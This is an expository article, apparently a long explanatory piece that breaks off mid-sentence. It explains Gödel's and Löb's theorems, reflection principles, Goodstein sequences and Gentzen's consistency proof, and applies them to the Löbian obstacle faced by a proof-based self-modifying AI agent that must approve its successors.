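# Can a weaker system certify a stronger one? What Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out

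## Formal systems, proof and soundness

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) and Löb's theorem (1955), both from mathematical logic, limit what a system of axioms can prove about its own reliability. They matter wherever one reasoning system must certify another. For example, a computer program that accepts a claim only once it has a proof might be able to switch on a successor that works the same way and acts on what it proves. The successor will reach conclusions the first program has never considered, so the first program must decide beforehand whether to accept them.

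An agent cannot check its future versions' conclusions one by one, since those conclusions do not exist yet. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 technical report by Fallenstein and Soares from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent than it is. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a reference article on the same problem, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not foresee its exact moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and so concluded, with good reason, that the search would favour moves that lead to wins.

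For a program that reasons by proof, the counterpart of the programmers' belief is the general statement that whatever the successor proves is true. Logicians sought statements of this sort long before anyone built such programs. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to secure all of mathematics by proving, with elementary methods, that its more powerful axioms never lead to a contradiction. Gödel tried to help in 1930 by proving the consistency of analysis (the theory of the real numbers) using only arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. To certify a system is to establish in advance that it has some stated property, so if Gödel had succeeded, a weaker system would have certified a stronger one. Instead, he discovered why such attempts fail.

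### What a formal system is

A formal system, also called a theory, is a set of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from them. A program must be able to recognise the axioms and check each use of a rule, so that it can check whether a given list of sentences is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The definition of a formal system doesn't require the axioms to be true or even consistent. By elementary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

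Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

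Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is about sets, and it can treat numbers as certain sets. Adding the axiom of choice gives ZFC, which is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. According to the Gödel entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ZFC without the axiom that an infinite set exists has the same proof-theoretic strength as PA.

### Proofs as numbers

The sentences of PA are about numbers, so PA can deal with proofs only if they are coded as numbers. Gödel assigned a number to each symbol and used these to compute a code number for each sentence and each list of sentences, much as computers store text as zeros and ones.

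Checking a proof is then a calculation. For each theory T there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a T-proof of the sentence whose code is y. Two further sentences follow from it:

- Prov_T(φ): some number is the code of a T-proof of φ.
- Con(T): no number is the code of a T-proof of 0 = 1.

These sentences about T can be written in the language of another theory. For example, Con(ZF) is a sentence about whole numbers, so PA's language can express it, but that doesn't mean PA can prove it.

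Con(T) is a Π1 sentence (read "pi-one"), which claims that every number passes some mechanical check, so one counterexample would refute it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence ("sigma-one"), which claims that at least one number passes some mechanical check. Prov_T(φ) is Σ1 because it claims that some number is the code of a correct proof of φ.

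If a Σ1 sentence is true, PA proves it. Some number passes the check, and because checking that number is a finite calculation, PA can reproduce the calculation and infer that such a number exists. *Back to Basics* (Smith 2009) shows that even Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, can prove every true Σ1 sentence. PA may not prove a true Π1 sentence. Testing the numbers in turn never finishes, so a proof needs a general argument, and the axioms may not supply one.

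A weak theory can therefore confirm a good deal about a strong one. If ZF proves φ, then PA proves Prov_ZF(φ), because every line of the ZF proof can be checked in PA. It does not follow that PA proves φ. Checking that a derivation follows ZF's axioms and rules is mechanical, and it does not establish that φ is true.

### Gödel's second theorem

By the second incompleteness theorem, if T is a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, then T does not prove its own consistency statement, Con(T).

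For the usual proof, "enough arithmetic" means a modest fragment of PA in which one can reason about codes and calculations. PA and ZF both qualify. The condition excludes the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, which is so limited that a program can decide every sentence in it. It also excludes some consistent theories, constructed by the logician Dan Willard, that are much weaker than PA but do prove their own consistency. His theories cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, and Gödel's argument depends on that fact.

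The argument needs three properties of Prov_T, which Löb put into their now standard form and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out for PA:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(φ). (This is the confirmation of a true Σ1 sentence by its example.)
2. T proves Prov_T(φ → ψ) → (Prov_T(φ) → Prov_T(ψ)). (Proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ combine into a proof of ψ.)
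3. T proves Prov_T(φ) → Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)). (Property 1 itself has a proof in T, for each φ.)

Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬Prov_T(G). The proof uses only this equivalence, not the popular reading of G as "I am not provable". If T proved G, it would prove Prov_T(G) by property 1 and ¬Prov_T(G) by the equivalence, so a consistent T does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough for T to reproduce. T proves that a proof of G would yield a proof of ¬Prov_T(G) by properties 1 and 2 and a proof of Prov_T(G) by property 3, and that the two together would yield a proof of 0 = 1. T therefore proves Con(T) → ¬Prov_T(G), and hence Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

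Whether a system can prove T consistent depends on how Con(T) is worded. Smith works through an alternative, which goes back to a remark of Gödel's, in which a derivation counts as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code number reaches the negation of its conclusion. If T is consistent, this change does not affect which sentences are provable. Yet a small fragment of PA proves, for any T, including ZFC and theories that are inconsistent in the ordinary sense, that T never proves both a sentence and its negation in this revised sense. Such a proof is therefore no evidence that T is consistent. When someone reports that a system has proved a theory consistent, it is worth asking which sentence the system proved.

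Gödel's theorem concerns only proof in T. Mathematicians have conclusive arguments that many theories are consistent, but each argument has to use something that the theory itself lacks. A proof of Con(T) in T would show little on its own, because inconsistent theories also prove their own consistency.

### Soundness and the reflection principle

Consistency is a weak requirement for a successor. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom gives a consistent theory. This theory proves the false statement that some number is the code of a PA-proof of 0 = 1, even though it also proves, for each particular number, that the number is not such a code. A program that reasoned from these axioms would never contradict itself, but it would wrongly predict that a search through PA's proofs will eventually find a contradiction.

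A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. The converse fails, since PA with the false axiom is consistent but not sound.

Putting soundness into arithmetic takes some care. The obvious candidate is a single sentence to the effect that every sentence T proves is true. But no formula in the language of T picks out the true sentences of that language, a result that usually goes under Alfred Tarski's name and that Gödel ran into during his attempt of 1930. Logicians make do with a separate sentence for each φ:

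Prov_T(φ) → φ

This family of sentences is the reflection principle for T. If φ is 0 = 1, the sentence amounts to Con(T), because T already refutes 0 = 1. Consistency is therefore one of infinitely many instances of reflection. A consistent T cannot prove that instance, so it cannot prove the whole family. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance only when it already proves φ. Even though all of PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers, PA cannot prove the general principle that would justify trusting them.

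For Π1 sentences, consistency guarantees soundness, provided the theory includes basic arithmetic. Suppose a consistent theory of this kind proved a false Π1 sentence. Some number would fail the sentence's check, and the theory could carry out the check on that number and refute the sentence, so it would be inconsistent. Many safety claims have this form. For example, "This program, run on this input, never enters a forbidden state" is a claim about every step of a computation, and one bad step would refute it. Anyone who wants only such guarantees from a successor needs to believe only that the successor's axioms are consistent. Trusting its proof that a search will eventually succeed requires a stronger assumption, as the program that waits for ever illustrates.

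### Three meanings of "stronger"

In logic, a theory U is stronger than a theory T if U proves everything T proves and more. ZF is stronger than PA in this sense, with numbers defined as sets.

People who build theorem provers often use "stronger" in a different sense, to mean that one program finds proofs sooner than another. Suppose two programs search exhaustively for proofs from PA's axioms, and one takes a second to prove a theorem that takes the other a century. Given unlimited time, they prove exactly the same sentences, so neither is logically stronger. Believing either program's theorems requires the same assumption about PA.

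Logical strength does affect speed. Gödel showed in 1936 that new axioms can shorten proofs enormously. His method produces a sentence equivalent to the claim that PA has no proof of that very sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols (a one followed by 10^100 zeros). PA proves the sentence, since a PA-proof can in principle rule out every shorter string one by one, but every such proof has at least a googolplex symbols. Adding Con(PA) to PA's axioms allows a proof of manageable length. Searching PA's proofs faster, however, never adds a theorem to PA.

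A system may also do more tasks than another, or do them better, and this has no fixed relation to axioms. Deep Blue played chess better than its programmers without proving theorems about arithmetic. "More capable" is the safer phrase for such a system, because a more capable successor might reason from stronger axioms than its predecessor, the same axioms, weaker ones, or nothing that could be called axioms. Gödel's and Löb's theorems restrict proofs about systems of equal or greater logical strength. They do not directly concern differences in speed or skill, and a successor's better performance is not enough to determine whether they apply.

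## Set theory can certify arithmetic, but arithmetic cannot certify set theory

ZF proves that PA is sound. PA cannot prove that ZF is sound, for a reason simpler than Gödel's second theorem. A theory that proves another sound also proves everything the other proves, and PA does not prove everything ZF proves.

### How ZF proves PA sound

The proof starts by constructing the natural numbers in ZF. The number 0 is the empty set, and the number after n is the set containing n and all of n's members, so 1 is {0} and 2 is {0, 1}. The axiom of infinity guarantees a set that contains 0 and, for every n it contains, the number after n. The smallest such set is N, the set of natural numbers. Addition and multiplication on N have the usual recursive definitions.

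Next, ZF defines truth for sentences of arithmetic. An equation is true if both sides have the same value. "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, "not φ" is true if φ is not, and "for every x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every n in N. These clauses determine the truth of each compound sentence from the truth of simpler ones. ZF turns them into a definition by using an infinite set that contains the codes of exactly the true sentences. PA's variables range over single numbers, and a single number cannot encode infinitely many truth values. PA can define truth only for sentences up to some fixed level of complexity.

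Once truth is defined, ZF can prove that PA's axioms are true. The axioms for addition and multiplication follow from the definitions. For an induction axiom, suppose that 0 has the property φ, and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. By ZF's axiom of separation, the numbers with property φ form a set. This set contains 0, and it contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. Since N is the smallest such set, every number has the property. The same argument covers all of PA's infinitely many induction axioms.

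PA's rules of inference preserve truth. For example, if φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true, then ψ is true. Since the axioms are also true, it follows by induction on the number of lines that every line of every PA-proof is true. ZF therefore proves in a single theorem that every sentence PA proves is true in N. For each particular φ, ZF also proves that φ is true in N exactly when φ holds, so it proves Prov_PA(φ) → φ. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives Con(PA).

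Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that much weaker axioms than ZFC's would suffice, and that the argument is as rigorous as any other by ordinary mathematical standards. It still did not satisfy the Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected PA was inconsistent. Some properties of numbers are uncomputable, so if someone produced PA-proofs of both P and not-P, there might be no way to find out which one holds. The ZF proof assumes that exactly one of them does, however many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in P. Anyone who doubts this will also doubt ZF, so the proof certifies PA only for those who already accept the part of set theory it uses.

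### Why a certified theory proves nothing new

Let T and U be theories that can both express the sentences of arithmetic, and let φ range over those sentences. Suppose that T proves Prov_U(φ) → φ for every φ. Then T proves every φ that U proves:

1. Let φ be a theorem of U. Prov_U(φ) is then a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it.
2. By assumption, T proves Prov_U(φ) → φ.
3. Therefore T proves φ.

The argument needs only that T includes Robinson arithmetic and that a program can check U's proofs. It uses no self-referential sentence and doesn't assume that either theory is consistent.

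ZF proves Con(PA), which PA does not prove if it is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove every instance of reflection for ZF. For example, it cannot prove "If ZF proves Con(PA), then PA is consistent." PA proves the "if" part, since ZF's proof of Con(PA) is a finite text that one can check in PA. If PA also proved the whole conditional, it would prove its own consistency.

The containment result alone does not prevent a theory from certifying itself, because every theory contains itself. Löb's theorem does prevent it, which has consequences for an agent that builds a copy of itself. The containment result already severely limits successors with different axioms. If a program accepts only successors that it can prove sound, no successor will ever prove an arithmetical sentence that does not follow from the program's own axioms.

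### Whether a certified successor can have shorter proofs

A certified successor may still be useful if it reaches theorems sooner, for instance by searching more cleverly. One might also hope that its proofs would be much shorter. Gödel's 1936 paper on the lengths of proofs shows how large such differences can be, and *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss 2021) gives the exact claim. Let Z0 be PA, let Z1 be second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers, and let each later theory add sets of the previous theory's sets. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of Z0 has a proof in Z1 with k steps but no proof in Z0 with f(k) or fewer steps. The same holds between Z1 and Z2, and between each later theory and the next.

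Gödel published this without a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved the version that measures a proof's length by its number of symbols in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski also proved it in 1971. Gödel had counted steps, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of that version.

In Gödel's speed-up results, the stronger theory has the shorter proofs. A certified successor is never stronger than its certifier, so any such speed-up is in the certifier's proofs. The successor's proofs cannot be drastically shorter than the certifier's, once the certificate itself counts towards the length. Suppose the successor U proves φ in n symbols. The certifier T can check this proof in a number of symbols bounded by a fixed power of n, which establishes Prov_U(φ), and then apply its certificate, a proof of Prov_U(φ) → φ. The resulting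 T-proof of φ is as long as the check and the certificate together. ZF's certificate for PA is short, so whenever PA has a short proof of something, ZF does too, up to a moderate factor.

A successor cannot get round this by taking a difficult lemma as an axiom. Let the lemma be that no ZF-proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than a googolplex symbols. ZF proves the lemma, but if ZF is consistent, its proof is enormous. By a theorem of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that Buss presents, the length is at least some fixed positive power of the googolplex. PA with the lemma added as an axiom proves it in one line. ZF can in principle prove this enlarged theory sound, because the lemma is a theorem of ZF. But any proof of soundness has to establish the lemma, so it is about as long as the proof that the new axiom was meant to avoid.

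A certified successor can save its predecessor the work of finding proofs. If it finds a short proof that the predecessor would have taken a century to discover, the predecessor can check that proof at once.

### Certifying consistency alone

Con(U) is a weaker claim than the soundness of U, but a similar limit applies to proving it in T. If T proves Con(U), and U includes basic arithmetic, then T proves every Π1 sentence that U proves.

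Let π be a Π1 theorem of U. As before, T proves that U proves π. By the earlier argument about Π1 sentences, T also proves that if π were false, U could refute it by calculation and would therefore be inconsistent. Since T proves Con(U), it proves π.

For this argument T must prove the general fact that U confirms every true Σ1 sentence. This takes somewhat more than Robinson arithmetic, but primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is enough. PRA is a weak theory, and its functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Logicians commonly identify it with the elementary methods that Hilbert allowed. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund 2020) explains why Hilbert wanted a consistency proof. On Hilbert's view, a Π1 sentence has a definite elementary meaning because anyone can test it on any given number.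 If PRA had proved that all of abstract mathematics is consistent, every Π1 sentence that mathematicians proved by abstract methods would also have had an elementary proof.

PA cannot give ZF even this weaker certificate. Con(PA) is a Π1 theorem of ZF, so if PA proved Con(ZF), it would prove Con(PA).

More generally, a consistent theory T that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove the consistency of any theory U that contains T. If T proved Con(U), then U would prove it too, and by Gödel's second theorem U would be inconsistent. Some number would then code a U-proof of 0 = 1. T would prove this, because checking a proof is a finite calculation, so T would prove both Con(U) and its negation and would be inconsistent too.

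Two consistent theories also cannot prove each other consistent, so two programs cannot get around Gödel's second theorem by certifying each other. If T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T), then Con(T) is a Π1 theorem of U. T proves every Π1 theorem of U because it proves Con(U), so T proves Con(T) and is inconsistent by the second theorem. The same argument applies to U.

These limits might be easier to accept if a proof of consistency were a good guarantee. It is a poor one. PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA), the theory behind the program that waits for ever, can obtain such a certificate from a sound theory. The proof of Gödel's second theorem is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives the equivalent form: PA proves that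 if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Now suppose that PA + ¬Con(PA) led to a contradiction. PA would then refute ¬Con(PA), which amounts to proving Con(PA). PA therefore proves

Con(PA) → Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)).

Adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives the right-hand side. So PA + Con(PA) proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, even though it refutes that theory's extra axiom. The consistency proof guarantees the truth of the theory's Π1 theorems, but not of its false theorem that a search through PA's proofs will find a contradiction.

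### Goodstein sequences

Claims that a search or calculation will finish also show what a theory gains from reflection. Reuben Goodstein published the standard example in 1944. His calculation starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with all exponents written the same way, so that 19 becomes 2^(2^2) + 2 + 1. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1. The next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and the calculation continues with larger and larger bases until the result is 0.

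Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 19 the next term is 7,625,597,484,990, and the one after that has 155 digits. The sequence from 4 begins more gently:

| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
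| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence does reach 0, after a number of steps that itself has more than 121 million digits.

The last column shows why every such sequence ends. Its entries are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite, and ω is the first ordinal after all the finite ones. We compare two of these expressions by their highest powers of ω first, as we compare ordinary numbers by their leading digits. Changing the base from 3 to 4 does not change the ordinal, since ω stands for the base in either case, but subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. The terms may grow for a very long time while their ordinals keep decreasing, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. All these ordinals are smaller than ε0 ("epsilon-nought"), the first ordinal above every finite tower ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), ....

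PA proves each individual case. "The sequence from 4 reaches 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, and the calculation is a proof, though it is too long for anyone to write out. A far shorter proof uses transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction to ordinals. By this principle, if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal up to some limit. PA proves the principle for each specific limit below ε0. The proof works up the tower one level at a time, and each new level requires ordinary induction on a more complicated property. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022), which works in a setting that includes sets of numbers, describes this method as a single computable function. Given a property and the height of the tower, the function outputs the proof. Each extra level adds one alternation of "for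 all" and "there exists" to the properties on which the proof uses induction.

This method of writing proofs is simple enough that PA can prove it works. PA therefore proves that, for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0. But a single PA-proof uses only finitely many induction axioms, so a proof of this kind reaches only a limited height. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA, if consistent, does not prove that every one of these sequences reaches 0.

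Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, gives an elementary proof of their result. It relies on Gerhard Gentzen's discovery in the 1930s that PA is consistent if no computable sequence of ordinals below ε0 falls for ever. ("Computable" here means computable by loops of the kind PRA allows.) Suppose such a sequence did fall for ever. Rathjen slows it down by inserting extra steps, until the whole numbers that appear in its ordinals grow no faster than the position in the sequence. Replacing ω with 2 in the first ordinal, 3 in the next, and so on then gives a sequence of positive numbers. The Goodstein sequence that starts from the first of these numbers is at least as large at every step, so it never reaches 0. This whole argument can be carried out in PA. If PA proved that every Goodstein sequence ends, it would therefore also prove that no such sequence of ordinals falls for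 ever, and so that PA is consistent.

Consistency shows the same gap between proving each case and proving the general claim. As Weaver explains, PA proves that for every n, PA proves "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". Either n is not such a code, and a calculation confirms this, or it is, and then PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The general statement that no n is such a code is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not always permit the step from "each case has a proof" to "every case is true", and the same holds for any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list.

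Reflection permits this step for PA's proofs, but it has to cover all numbers at once. Uniform reflection for PA is the following principle, one for each formula φ(x):

For every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Let φ(n) be "the sequence from n reaches 0". PA already proves that, for every n, φ(n) has a PA-proof, so PA with uniform reflection proves that every sequence reaches 0. ZF proves this too, because it proves that all of PA's theorems are true, which implies uniform reflection. Freund cites a result of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding uniform reflection to PA has the same effect as adding transfinite induction up to ε0 for every property that PA can express.

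The sentence-by-sentence version, Prov_PA(φ) → φ, is too weak here. If PA proves φ, it also proves that instance. If PA doesn't prove φ, the instance follows from the true Π1 sentence "PA does not prove φ". All the instances together therefore follow from PA and true Π1 sentences. Freund explains that adding such sentences to a theory never increases the collection of computable functions that the theory proves always give an answer. The function that counts the steps in a Goodstein sequence eventually outgrows every function in PA's collection, so neither the instances nor Con(PA), which is also a true Π1 sentence, would let PA prove that this function always gives an answer. A program with PA's axioms would need to accept uniform reflection as a new axiom. The enlarged theory does not prove its own reflection principle, so repeating the step produces a sequence of increasingly strong theories.

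### Gentzen's proof

In the examples so far, the certifying theory has contained the other theory or the arithmetic they share, except where PA + Con(PA) proves a false theory consistent. Gentzen's consistency proof of 1936 shows that a theory can certify a correct theory without being stronger than it. He proved Con(PA) in what amounts to PRA plus transfinite induction up to ε0 for properties that a program can check on each ordinal.

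Rathjen describes Gentzen's 1938 version of the proof, which assigns an ordinal below ε0 to every PA-proof. A procedure then turns any supposed proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. PRA can compute both the ordinals and the procedure, and it can prove that the ordinals decrease at each step, but it cannot prove that no such infinite sequence exists.

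Chow defines the ordinals below ε0 as finite nested lists, in response to the concern that reasoning about ε0 might require more faith in infinity than PA does. The empty list [] is 0, [[]] is 1, [[],[]] is 2, and [[[]]] is ω. Within a list, the entries may never increase from left to right. Two lists are compared by the first entries that differ, and if one list is the beginning of the other, the shorter list is smaller. A program can do all this without any infinite set. Infinity comes in only with the claim that every decreasing sequence of such lists stops, which Chow proves by induction on the depth of nesting.

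Neither Gentzen's theory nor PA is logically stronger than the other. Gentzen's theory proves Con(PA), which PA cannot, but it lacks PA's ordinary induction for properties in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate. The second incompleteness theorem rules out Hilbert's plan of proving Con(PA) from a selection of PA's own theorems, but not a proof from different assumptions. Whether Gentzen's assumptions are safer than PA's is a matter of judgement, because they require induction only for much simpler properties but extend it far beyond the natural numbers. Voevodsky knew of Gentzen's proof and found it no more convincing than the one from set theory.

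The containment result also determines how much Gentzen's theory can certify. The theory doesn't prove everything PA proves, so it cannot prove PA sound. Because it proves PA consistent, it also proves all of PA's Π1 theorems. According to *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), Gentzen's techniques can also show that every Σ1 sentence PA proves is true. So when PA proves that a particular search will succeed, the search does succeed, which a consistency proof alone doesn't guarantee.

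PA cannot prove Gentzen's theory consistent in return. Con(PA) is one of that theory's Π1 theorems, so PA would have to prove it too.

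## An agent that builds a copy of itself

If one theory proves a second theory sound, it already proves all of the second theory's arithmetical theorems. This rules out many successors, but not one with the same axioms. That is the most natural case, because a program that fixes a bug in its own code or starts a second copy of itself on another machine has no reason to change its axioms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such programs in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, which approve further agents in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a later description of research on the same problem, a set of properties tiles if, whenever a predecessor and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. Ideally,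 the properties that make an agent safe would tile.

### The parent's argument

The parent agent, A1, has a goal and a theory T, which consists of PA and a description of A1's surroundings. For example, A1 might control a reservoir's valves, with the goal of preventing an overflow this year. Let Good(b) be the sentence "if the agent does b, the goal is met". A1's one rule is to do b only after finding a T-proof of Good(b). Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay critical of the draft's conclusions, notes how idealised this setting is. The agents have perfect information about their environment and complete control over it, so such a proof guarantees success.

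One of A1's possible actions is to build A0, an agent with the same goal, theory and rule. A0 will have longer to search for proofs, so it may find a good action that A1 has not thought of. Under its own rule, A1 may build A0 only if it can prove that doing so meets the goal. Suppose A1 can already show that A0 will do something. It still has to show that whatever A0 does will be good, and the obvious argument runs as follows:

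1. Suppose A0 does b.
2. A0 does an action only after finding a T-proof that the action is good.
3. So T proves Good(b). In symbols, Prov_T(Good(b)).
4. So b is good.
5. A0 does b, so the goal is met.

A1 can establish line 2 by reading A0's program, and line 3 follows. Line 5 follows by elementary logic. The step from line 3 to line 4 uses the reflection principle, Prov_T(φ) → φ, with Good(b) as φ. Since A1 reasons in T, the argument works only if T proves this instance of its own reflection principle.

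If A1 had A0's proof, it could check the proof and conclude Good(b) directly, without this step. Abram Demski, a researcher who replied at length to Rogers, makes this point in the comments on the essay. An agent that can fully simulate its future self will find no particular step to reject. But a parent gains little by building a successor if it must first work through all of the successor's reasoning.

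### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The theorem applies to any T with enough arithmetic for Prov_T to have the three properties used in the proof of Gödel's second theorem.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates how surprising this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Someone who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true might still feel safe claiming that if it is provable, it is true. But a theory that could prove even that claim would also prove the hypothesis, and would be unsound if the hypothesis were false.

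The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". The method that produces Gödel's sentence also produces L. Assume that T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ. Then each of these lines is a theorem of T:

1. L ↔ (Prov_T(L) → φ). (By the construction of L.)
2. Prov_T(L → (Prov_T(L) → φ)). (T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, and whatever T proves, it proves to be provable.)
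3. Prov_T(L) → Prov_T(Prov_T(L) → φ). (From line 2, by the second property of Prov_T, which combines proofs.)
4. Prov_T(L) → (Prov_T(Prov_T(L)) → Prov_T(φ)). (From line 3, by combining proofs again.)
5. Prov_T(L) → Prov_T(Prov_T(L)). (The third property of Prov_T.)
6. Prov_T(L) → Prov_T(φ). (From lines 4 and 5.)
7. Prov_T(φ) → φ. (The assumption.)
8. Prov_T(L) → φ. (From lines 6 and 7.)
9. L. (From lines 1 and 8.)
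10. Prov_T(L). (T has just proved L, so it proves that L is provable.)
11. φ. (From lines 8 and 10.)

The argument uses the assumption only at line 7. If L were about truth instead of provability, no assumption would be needed, since "if φ is true, then φ" is trivial. The argument would then prove every sentence, which is Curry's paradox. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it has a formula for provability in T but none for truth.

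To complete its argument about A0, A1 needs T to prove Prov_T(Good(b)) → Good(b) for every action b that A0 might take. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Good(b) for each b, including closing every outlet during a flood. If T is sound and at least one of these actions is bad, A1 cannot complete the argument. If T proves every action good, A1 could pick one at random without needing A0 to search for proofs.

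Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this failure the Löbian obstacle. It occurs even when A0 is no more capable than A1. The same argument fails for a copy that runs at half A1's speed, because the copy still reasons from T.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is the contradiction 0 = 1. The assumption is then equivalent to Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

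Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

A more cautious goal does not help A1. Suppose the goal is only that the system never enters a forbidden state, which makes Good(b) a Π1 sentence. A1 then needs to prove only that T is consistent, but T does not prove that either.

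### Giving each successor weaker axioms

A parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. If the parent A1 reasons in ZF and its successor A0 in PA, line 3 of the parent's argument becomes Prov_PA(Good(b)). ZF proves PA sound, so A1 can conclude Good(b), provided the language of arithmetic can express Good(b).

Longer chains need more theories. Leaving aside the axioms that describe the surroundings, let T_0 be PA, and let each T_(n+1) be T_n plus uniform reflection for T_n. An agent with T_5 can approve a successor with T_4, which can approve one with T_3, and so on. The fifth successor has PA, and the list has no weaker theory for a sixth.

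Starting the chain at an infinite ordinal makes its length more flexible, but the chain must still end. Let T_ω combine all the theories T_0, T_1, T_2, .... It proves each of them sound, so an agent with T_ω can approve a successor with T_n for any n. But the agent must choose an n, and that choice limits how many generations can follow. Adding reflection for T_ω gives T_(ω+1), and the list continues through the ordinals. An agent with T_(ω+3) can put off the choice for three generations. An agent with T_(ω·2) chooses an n, gives its successor T_(ω+n), and leaves another choice to the agent that eventually has T_ω. In every such chain the ordinals decrease from one agent to the next, so the chain must end, just as every Goodstein sequence does. Logicians can construct endless chains of ever weaker theories by other means, but these are among the repairs to the agent and have their own drawbacks.

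Each generation also loses the ability to prove some theorems. An agent that uses T_1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but its successor, which uses PA, cannot. Suppose a program computes the Goodstein sequence from a given starting number until it reaches 0, then opens a valve. The successor could not approve a plan that depends on the valve opening for every starting number. Similarly, every T_(n+1) proves the Π1 sentence Con(T_n), which T_n does not.

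Few practical tasks depend on theorems like these. Losing the ability to approve further changes is more serious for a self-modifying program. Each rewrite uses up a level, even if it only fixes a bug and leaves the goal and the rule for acting unchanged. Each version may be faster and more skilful than the last, but its axioms are weaker, and eventually one version cannot approve any successor on the list.

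### Limits on proof length

Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so suppose A0 considers only proofs of at most n characters. A1 then needs only the weaker claim that if Good(b) has a T-proof of at most n characters, then b is good. T proves this claim for every b and every n, because either such a proof exists and T proves Good(b), or none exists and T can confirm this by checking every string of up to n characters.

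So A1 can in principle approve any copy whose search has a fixed limit, but the proof is useless in practice because it amounts to carrying out the copy's entire search in advance. With an alphabet of 50 characters, a search through only the strings of length 100 would cover about 10^170 of them. A1 needs a certificate that is much shorter than the reasoning it covers.

Critch's theorem concerns such certificates. Write Prov_k(φ) for "φ has a T-proof of at most k characters". Critch measures length in characters because a proof of three lines could have lines too long for any computer to store. The theory may be PA with numbers in binary and with abbreviations allowed, so that writing the number k takes only about log k characters. Let p(k) be a statement about k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem is:

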